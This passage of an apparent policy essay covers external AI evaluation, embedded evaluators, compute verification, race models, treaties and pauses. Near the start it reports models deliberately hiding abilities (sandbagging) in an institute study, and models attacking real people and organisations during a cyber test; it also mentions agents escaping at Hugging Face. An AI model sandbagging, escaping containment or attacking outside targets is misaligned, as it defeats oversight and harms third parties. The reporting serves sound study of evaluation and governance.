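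In late 2025 researchers at the British institute played a game in which one team altered several models so that some of them hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify those. The second team could not do so reliably by watching the models' behaviour, but a little extra training on a single correct example consistently brought out the hidden abilities. The training sometimes also improved models that had no hidden abilities, so it works better for finding out what a model can do than for proving that it was hiding something. It also requires a developer to let outsiders retrain the model, which many agreements do not allow.

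Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that even a perfect test of a finished model would come too late for dangers that arise during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A company's safety also depends on how it monitors its own agents and what it does when one misbehaves. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it gains from this argument, but the events of July support it.

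Safety institutes can cause accidents themselves when they test models. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during one of the British institute's cyber tests. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that by 1 October the institute had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and redesigned some of them, and was resuming most of the work. The companies, which have far more money, had made similar mistakes. The incident counts against the institute's precautions, but a regulator would want a developer to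 respond the same way, by disclosing the failure and stopping work until it had fixed the cause.

### Access by consent

The British institute depends on the goodwill of foreign companies, and of a foreign government, for everything it learns about unreleased models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from the British until an American review was complete. The institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

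In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", which implies that the access could end again.

Compulsory access would solve this only for companies under a government's jurisdiction. The EU can demand access to models on its market, but a developer could delay a European launch, and the EU cannot compel an American company to give access to a model that it uses only in California. The United States could compel its own developers by statute but has chosen not to.

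### Evaluators inside the companies

Private organisations have meanwhile been offered a place inside AI laboratories, which no government tester has. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety promises.

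Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least \$1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes there that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a laboratory should assess it.

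In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that takes no payment for its assessments, and said that METR would publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio as an evaluator. In an earlier project, METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, then estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from explaining its estimates in more detail. No government has published anything comparable about the pace of work inside a frontier developer.

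OpenAI's programme had a worse start. In October it dismissed three employees, and two of them believed that their contacts with outside evaluators were the reason, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations:

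- Apollo Research examines whether models could work against OpenAI in secret and whether anyone would notice.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training.

Apollo has the best-documented terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say so.

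This is less than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to freely, and that Transluce sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The critics are right that the arrangements fall short of the pledge, but a team of six with four months and access to unreleased models and training data will probably learn more than an institute that gets a finished model shortly before launch.

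Access alone would not be enough. When METR and the research group Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A government inspector with a warrant would have had just as much material to analyse.

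### Who could stop a model

If the British institute found, a week before a release, that a model reliably broke out of its test environment and attacked other computers, it could tell the developer and British ministers and publish the finding, but it could not delay the release. The American centre would be in the same position, and its findings might not go beyond the White House. The European Commission could act only after the release, and it would need evidence, whether its own or from others.

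Developers often fix the faults that testers find, because no company wants an official report that it ignored a warning. This works as long as the fix takes little time or money, but it would be a weaker protection if the fix meant giving up months of training while a competitor launched.

The White House's reported request to keep new models from the British suggests that a government can influence who gets a model without any new law. But such pressure depends on the president's wishes, not on test results. A narrow statute could tie the two together. If the institute demonstrated a dangerous fault in a model, the developer could not release the model, or let it act unsupervised inside the company, until it had repaired the fault. Officials could apply this rule without defining friendly AI, but they would need to see the model early enough, and the law would have to specify which faults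 count.

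## International agencies and the problem of rivalry

A statute that let American officials hold back a dangerous model would bind only the developers that American courts can reach. If a foreign rival continued the same work, the American company would lose time and the danger would remain. An agreement between states could solve this, but the early pessimists expected states to refuse one or to cheat.

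### The early case against a treaty

McGinnis thought international institutions could not verify even a ban on making nuclear weapons, and that AI would be far harder to check. He called verification a "nonstarter" for both a general AI treaty and one limited to AI weapons. He also thought the United States should not give up the technology, because it gains more than other countries from world peace and so has the strongest reason to maintain that peace. Few other governments would accept that argument, and a treaty would need their agreement.

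The nuclear inspectors' record is better than McGinnis allowed. He treated failures to enforce a rule as failures to detect violations. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that North Korea's plutonium did not match what the country had declared. North Korea later got its bomb because other countries could not agree on how to stop it. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, the agency checked the records and found them consistent. The agency missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and its member states then gave it wider powers.

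James Miller, the economist who expected most nations to violate an AGI treaty in secret, set out his views in *Singularity Rising* (2012). His argument depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that a state gains $G$ if it cheats without being caught and loses $L$ if it is caught. Cheating then fails to pay only if the chance of detection is above

$$\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If a state gains twice as much by cheating undetected as it loses by being caught, inspectors need to catch two cheats in three to deter it. If the winner of the race takes nearly everything, and the gain is nineteen times the loss, they need to catch 95 per cent. Verification therefore has to work much better for a treaty on AGI than for one on fishing quotas.

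In *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman thought that such high stakes might also make leaders more willing to cooperate. A government that might lose the race, or lose control of its own system, has a strong reason to prefer an agreement. His proposed machine inspectors, which would report violations without revealing anything else, would remove a common excuse for refusing inspection. But both sides would have to trust the inspectors, and nobody has yet built one that rival states would accept.

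### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the fear that the least careful competitor might win into a small mathematical model. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. Each team then chooses a level of precaution $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

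A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=1$, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the precautions depend on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses $s=\mu/(ne)$.
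- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses $s=c/((n-1)e+1)$.
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses $s=\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team.

Any result above 1 counts as 1.

In an example with $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.6. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses precautions of 0.67, and the winner has a 33 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the strongest chooses 0.5, and the risk is 50 per cent. If each knows every team's capability, the leader knows that the second team could score 1.2 by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, the leader limits its own precautions to 0.3, and the risk is 70 per cent.

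Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might produce, with the same $\mu$ and $e$, the risk of disaster is:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk because each has a smaller chance of winning and the runner-up is usually closer. Knowing its own capability never makes a team more careful than it would be without that knowledge, and weaker teams cut their precautions to compensate. Also learning about rivals raises the risk slightly at these values of $\mu$ and enmity $e$, but lowers it at some others. Reducing enmity lowers the risk too. With five fully informed teams, halving $e$ cuts it from 67 to 45 per cent.

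Real developers are probably closest to the last column, because they publish test scores and can compare themselves with their rivals within days. But teams in the model can't make agreements, so when they learn how strong their rivals are, they can respond only by going faster. If an inspector reported on precautions, each team could promise to be careful for as long as the others were. The model is therefore a good argument against publicizing who is ahead, but it gives little reason to oppose inspection.

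### Proposals for an agency

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. They wanted an international authority to inspect projects above some threshold of capability or compute, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and limit how widely they released their models. They thought tracking compute and energy use could help a great deal. Projects below the threshold would need no licence, and each country would still decide for itself what an AI may say.

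António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the following month that he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. An advisory body he appointed was more cautious. Its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small UN office. It left open the possibility of creating an agency with powers of verification and enforcement later if the risks became more serious.

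In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four possible international agencies: one to build scientific agreement about AI's risks, one to set standards and monitor compliance, one to spread access to the technology and one to bring researchers together to work on safety. They saw a conflict between spreading powerful systems and keeping them out of dangerous hands.

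*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how well states oversee their airlines. It would check whether a country's own regulator enforced the agreed standards. Members would refuse imports whose production had relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could restrict exports of AI chips to it. This would give states a commercial reason to join and leave most inspections to national regulators. Its weakness is that the largest markets also have the largest AI companies. A ban on goods made with American or Chinese AI would hurt the countries imposing it, so they might hesitate.

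The proposals leave less room for a treaty like Grant Wilson's, under which experts would decide which research to prohibit. They would mostly regulate large projects that already exist.

### Chips in place of uranium

The IAEA counts nuclear material. Its rule of thumb is that 8 kilograms of plutonium might be enough for a bomb, and inspectors try to notice if that much goes missing. An AI inspector would count chips and check how long they run and what they run. At the speed Meta reported for H100s, about 7,900 of them could complete $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in a year.

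Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Uranium ore comes from many countries, whereas a handful of companies make AI processors and their memory. Chips can also have serial numbers, and they break or become outdated after some years, so a register of new chips would eventually cover most of those worth using.

The comparison fails on several other points. The amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb has hardly changed since 1945, but an AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. The 7,900 chips would then fall to about 1,300 after one year and 220 after two. Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched and pick up traces from enrichment plants with a cotton swab, but a chip looks the same whether it has trained a dangerous model or answered routine questions. Stolen model weights can also be copied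 endlessly, unlike plutonium.

The IAEA mostly checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't make them, and the five official nuclear powers accept only limited inspections of their own civilian sites. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to inspect the leaders in AI. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet or Russian inspectors watched one in Utah.

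### How an inspection could work

Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, gave the first detailed design for checking large training runs. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) Under his scheme:

1. Chipmakers record who buys each advanced chip, and owners report later sales. Inspectors occasionally check that the chips are where the register puts them.
2. Now and then, each chip takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but anyone with the weights can check that they match it.
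3. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the program, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals.
4. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their stored hashes. The developer has to show which recorded run produced each one.
5. The inspector repeats short, randomly chosen stretches of that run on a machine both sides trust, and checks that the results agree with the record.

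If the developer cannot explain a hash, it has probably trained something it did not declare. The inspector can also use the record to check how much compute a run used and whether the run broke an agreed rule about data or methods.

The inspector doesn't need to check every chip. If a hidden run used a fraction $f$ of the chips at a site, the chance that a random sample of $m$ chips includes at least one of them is about

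$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

Suppose the owner of a site with 100,000 chips secretly uses 8,000 of them. A random sample of 50 chips has a 98.5 per cent chance of including at least one of the 8,000. This assumes that the chips took snapshots during the secret run and that the owner didn't tamper with them. A government that owns the chips has the engineers, time and physical access to tamper with them, so the second assumption is much harder to guarantee than the first.

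Sampling also can't find chips that are missing from the register. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and the register missed 1 per cent of them, 100,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for the $5 \times 10^{26}$ run described in earlier sections. An agency would need other ways to find a secret site.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Large purchases, and chips that have moved | Smuggled chips, and those sold before it began | Companies and export officials have partial records; no international register exists |
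| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips at known sites, and signs of a large training run | Unknown sites, and work that stops before inspectors arrive | Common in nuclear and chemical arms control; no treaty provides for it in AI |
| Records of training runs | Undeclared runs on registered chips, and breaches of rules on compute or data | Chips off the register, and harmful uses of a finished model | Researchers have tested parts on small models; no working system exists |
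| Power and satellite monitoring | Large buildings, cooling equipment and grid connections | What the chips compute, and work spread over small sites | In use by governments and private analysts |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, false records and the purpose of the work | Projects whose staff are loyal, frightened or few | California and the EU have domestic rules; no international channel exists |

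States can use some verification methods without one another's consent. These include power monitoring, satellite monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, according to *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Power and satellite monitoring work much better on today's large data centres than on small, scattered ones.

Inspectors inside a data centre could also watch the traffic between its machines. Training usually requires chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly, while answering customers' questions requires much less communication between groups of machines. A site that claimed only to serve customers could therefore accept a limit on the connections between those groups. Training methods like DiLoCo make such a limit less reliable because they need far less communication. Reinforcement learning does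 too, because much of the work is generating answers, which looks like ordinary use.

Whistleblowers can reveal activity that monitoring instruments can't detect. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, and an Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. A secret project with 100,000 chips would need builders, electricians and engineers as well as researchers, and any of them might talk. They would need a safe way to reach the agency, and in a country that treats such reports as treason, very few would use it.

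Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They stressed that many of the devices don't exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent. They also warned that whoever controlled such a system might abuse it.

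Several weak detection methods can be effective together. If five methods each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent. But a government that hides a data centre will also silence its staff and falsify its electricity records, so the methods would tend to fail together and the true chance would be lower.

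Secrecy is the hardest remaining problem. An inspector who can read a developer's weights, data and programs can steal the advantage the developer's government wants to protect. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem when they wanted to confirm that an object was a warhead without learning its design. American and Russian scientists built prototype instruments that took measurements behind a barrier and showed only a pass or a fail. Shavit's hashes and trusted machine do a similar job, but both sides would have to be sure that the machine neither leaked secrets nor contained a back door.

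### What states have signed

None of the AI summits that governments have held since Bletchley Park in 2023 has produced a limit on training. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. A year later, both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi summit's voluntary declaration. The summits attracted more countries as they moved away from catastrophic risk.

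The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign after it opened for signature in September 2024, but China has not signed. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They need not apply the treaty to national security, and it largely excludes research and development. They can also choose how to apply its principles to private companies. Parties report to one another on how they carry out the treaty, but it does not provide for inspections of data centres.

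In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policies, and its remit excludes military AI. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A few months earlier, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai, but has not offered to let the organisation inspect Chinese training runs.

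These results fit the distinction between an agency that shares knowledge and one that restrains its members. States have created agencies to share knowledge despite their rivalry, and even American opposition didn't stop the UN panel, but they have not seriously begun to negotiate an agency that would restrain them.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a limit on training, have made slightly more progress with each other than at the UN. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Trump administration and the Chinese government agreed to new AI safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held their first AI dialogue that September, during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China,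 US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

When Xi visited Washington days later, the two sides agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that the next round would be in November (*Urgent*, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face had shown why such a channel might help. If escaped American AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody in Washington had ordered it.

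A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents needs rules that don't exist yet. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end. Chinese technology policy specialist Paul Triolo noted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a common threshold for telling each other. Some American states already require reports, but Congress has not passed a national rule.

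On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American negotiator, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the same officials were negotiating with China on safety while trying to keep it behind in AI.

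Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for the follow-up talks. By the Chinese account, Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent announced the next day that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, which nobody has explained. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

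Trump added that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he didn't say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. During the same trip he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal with one rival. Another meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

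The talks are modest evidence against at least the strongest form of the rivalry premise. The most intense competitors in AI are willing to discuss its dangers, and the talks sped up after a serious accident, as Shulman's argument would suggest. But the competitors have not offered to slow AI development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit might already have achieved close to the most the relationship allows. He thought China was near enough to the lead to believe it could catch up (VOA).

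### Technical gaps or unwillingness

No state has accepted international inspection of its large training runs, or a limit on them that inspectors could check, partly because nobody has a tested way to confirm what a rival's chips are computing without exposing the rival's secrets. Existing chips lack the features that Shavit's scheme needs, and new ones would take years to design and install. A government that signed a strict limit now would have to rely on satellites, spies, paper records and site visits to check whether its rivals were complying.

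Technical gaps do not appear to be the main obstacle, because the United States and China have not agreed even to measures that need no new technology. They could exchange lists of data centres above 100 megawatts, notify each other before a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or let resident inspectors count the chips going into a building. Each of these would reveal much less than inspecting a model's weights. Neither country requires its own developers to get approval before a large training run, so inspectors would also have no common rule to check.

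The technology is also missing partly because governments have been unwilling. They spend billions on nuclear verification, satellites and seismic stations because they signed treaties that needed them, or expected to. AI verification has had little money and few engineers by comparison. But better tools could make leaders more willing. A president who refuses a treaty because the other side would cheat can no longer give that reason once inspectors can catch cheating, and would have to admit it if he simply wants to win.

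Arms control offers some evidence that political will can change before verification tools do. Soviet leaders had long rejected most on-site inspections as spying. In 1986 they accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe, and a year later they agreed to let Americans monitor the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk. Inspectors could have watched a factory gate just as well in 1960, but by 1987 the Soviet government had changed its mind about the value of an agreement.

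McGinnis and Miller were therefore too pessimistic about verifying large training runs, but more accurate about what states would accept. Their pessimism about detecting smaller projects may still prove right, because inspectors will have less evidence to use as training methods improve. A chip register would work best if it began while a few factories still make nearly all the advanced chips and the largest runs still need tens of thousands of them. Inspectors would have to find any chips sold before the register began by other means.

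## Research bans and pauses

A chip register would also let states enforce measures stricter than inspection, such as a halt to large training runs or a ban on the research behind them. Few people defended such bans before 2015. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment because nobody had ever permanently given up such a general technology, and they saw no theoretical reason to believe that anybody could.

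### Technologies that people gave up

Bill McKibben, an environmental writer mainly worried about genetic engineering, wanted AGI research to stop. As precedents, he cited China giving up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently abandoning the insecticide DDT, the ozone-destroying gases called CFCs, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. They added that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not, and that American farmers widely grow modified crops.

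The replies about China and Japan prove only that neither country gave up the technology permanently. Japan's rulers restricted gunmaking for more than two centuries, and even a tenth of that time would help people trying to make AI safe. But the rulers could do this because they had defeated their rivals at home and faced no serious foreign threat until American warships arrived in 1853. Even so, farmers kept guns to protect their crops, and historians dispute how much Japan gave up. The Ming court ended its ocean voyages after 1433, when it also had no rival fleet to fear, though smugglers went on trading. Both cases fit the rivalry premise, since rulers gave up the technology when nobody nearby could use it against them.

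CFCs are a better precedent because rival states gave them up together. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased them out. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was making one of the banned gases again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The ban survived cheating partly because chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and partly because scientists could detect the gas in the air. A secret training run gives off heat, but it releases nothing that scientists on another continent could sample.

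James Hughes argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. He also thought the ban on biological weapons was a bad example of relinquishing a technology, because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research, and none should. Soviet conduct supports him on biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against them, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme, partly under the cover of civilian research. Human cloning is evidence against his claim that bans move work abroad. Dozens of countries prohibit it, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep. China also imprisoned a scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies. But the demand for human cloning is small compared with the demand for AGI, which would come from almost every industry.

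None of these is a general technology, so Sotala and Yampolskiy are still right that no precedent exists. They were less fair about theory, since Berglas and Branwen had already explained how relinquishment might work through control of a physical input that few factories can make.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil suggested "fine-grained relinquishment", in which a society bans the dangerous parts of a technology but lets general work on it continue, as the biological weapons treaty does. Kurzweil feared that such measures would not be enough for AGI, but the idea has lasted better than Joy's broad relinquishment. Most recent proposals would leave existing AI in use and forbid only very large training runs, or systems that design their own successors. These proposals work only if the dangerous parts of AI can be separated from the rest, which Hughes doubted.

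### Four kinds of pause

People use the word "pause" for measures that have little in common, and the early objections apply to them very unevenly.

| Measure | Who decides | Premises it has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's temporary halt | The firm | Rivalry, in its commercial form |
| Coordinated slowdown | Several firms or states | Rivalry; concealment, because each will want to check the others; competence, if it ends only when somebody judges the models safe |
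| Legal cap on training | A legislature, or states by treaty | Rivalry and concealment; definition, which a compute threshold largely answers; single defector, if the cap is meant to rule out catastrophe |
| Permanent ban on research | States, by treaty | Concealment, rivalry and single defector; definition, unless the ban covers nearly all AI research |

A firm that halts its own training knows what it is halting and needs no inspector, but the halt does nothing about its competitors' models. A permanent ban is the hardest of the four measures in every other way, but the competence premise matters least for it because nobody ever has to decide when AI has become safe. The other three all require that decision.

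Scientists have coordinated a slowdown before. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories complied until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules. But the field was small, its members knew one another, and hardly any money yet depended on the results.

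### From slowing down to shutting down

In December 2022 Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She complained that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down almost without discussion. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as nuclear power, human genetic modification and some medical research. Many of these slowdowns needed no treaty, because people in different countries separately decided that the work was too dangerous or distasteful.

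She also questioned whether AI is an arms race at all, since a race that may kill the winner is a poor one to enter. Suppose that a country values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If it stays out, its rival can be careful, and the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. Staying out is then worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. If the country races, it wins half the time, so a safe outcome is worth 0.75 on average. Racing pays only if the risk of disaster stays below

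$$1-\frac{0.45}{0.75}=40\%.$$

On these numbers, anyone who thinks the danger is small, as McGinnis did, will find racing obviously right, but someone who thinks a race would probably end in disaster should stay out even if the rival doesn't. The argument about rivalry is therefore partly an argument about how dangerous AGI is, and a government's willingness to hold back could change with its estimate of the danger.

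On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who incorporated the company that became xAI that same month. No major laboratory announced a pause in response.

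In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious extent, he argued, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models teach researchers a great deal about what can go wrong. This is a reasonable argument about technical research, but governments could have begun drafting laws and designing inspections without a more capable model to study.

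Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for *Time* a week later, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the compute that anyone may use in training, then lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

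In 2008, Yudkowsky called relinquishment impossible because it tends to need everyone's cooperation, and he hoped that one careful group would build safe AGI first. In his 2023 *Time* article, he called for a halt because he had come to expect that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He thought that making it safe might take decades and that nobody was on course to be ready. He also took a little hope from friends' reports that people outside the industry, when they first heard of the danger, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI.

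He still believed that a single defector could ruin everything, which explains his support for air strikes. A coalition prepared to use force doesn't need unanimous consent, but it does need to find the defectors. By 2023, frontier training required clusters that a state could detect. He had not assumed this earlier, when he expected AGI to come from a new insight.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter appeal to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The appeal set no end date, unlike the six-month letter, and did not specify how to identify or punish forbidden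 work.

### A ban written out in full

The most detailed answer to those questions came a month later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which in 2010 had expected such a treaty to be hard to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would form an executive council, which others could join later.

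The draft has two compute thresholds:

- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, the coalition's authorities must approve and monitor the training.

Training runs below the lower threshold would need no permission, and people could go on using existing models. The upper threshold is one hundredth of California's. A company could train a model the size of GPT-3 with approval, but training DeepSeek's R1 again, at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, would be illegal. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and setting a threshold too high could be a fatal mistake.

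The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and gather them in facilities that inspectors can monitor. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about \$500,000 in 2025. At the speed Meta reported for its own training, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. A hundred such clusters working over the internet could reach the upper threshold in 18 days, if communication between them caused no delay. The coalition would therefore need informants and intelligence services as well as inspectors, and the draft provides for both.

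States outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If anyone worked towards superintelligence, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against weapons programmes, which have a mixed record. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear programme in secret.

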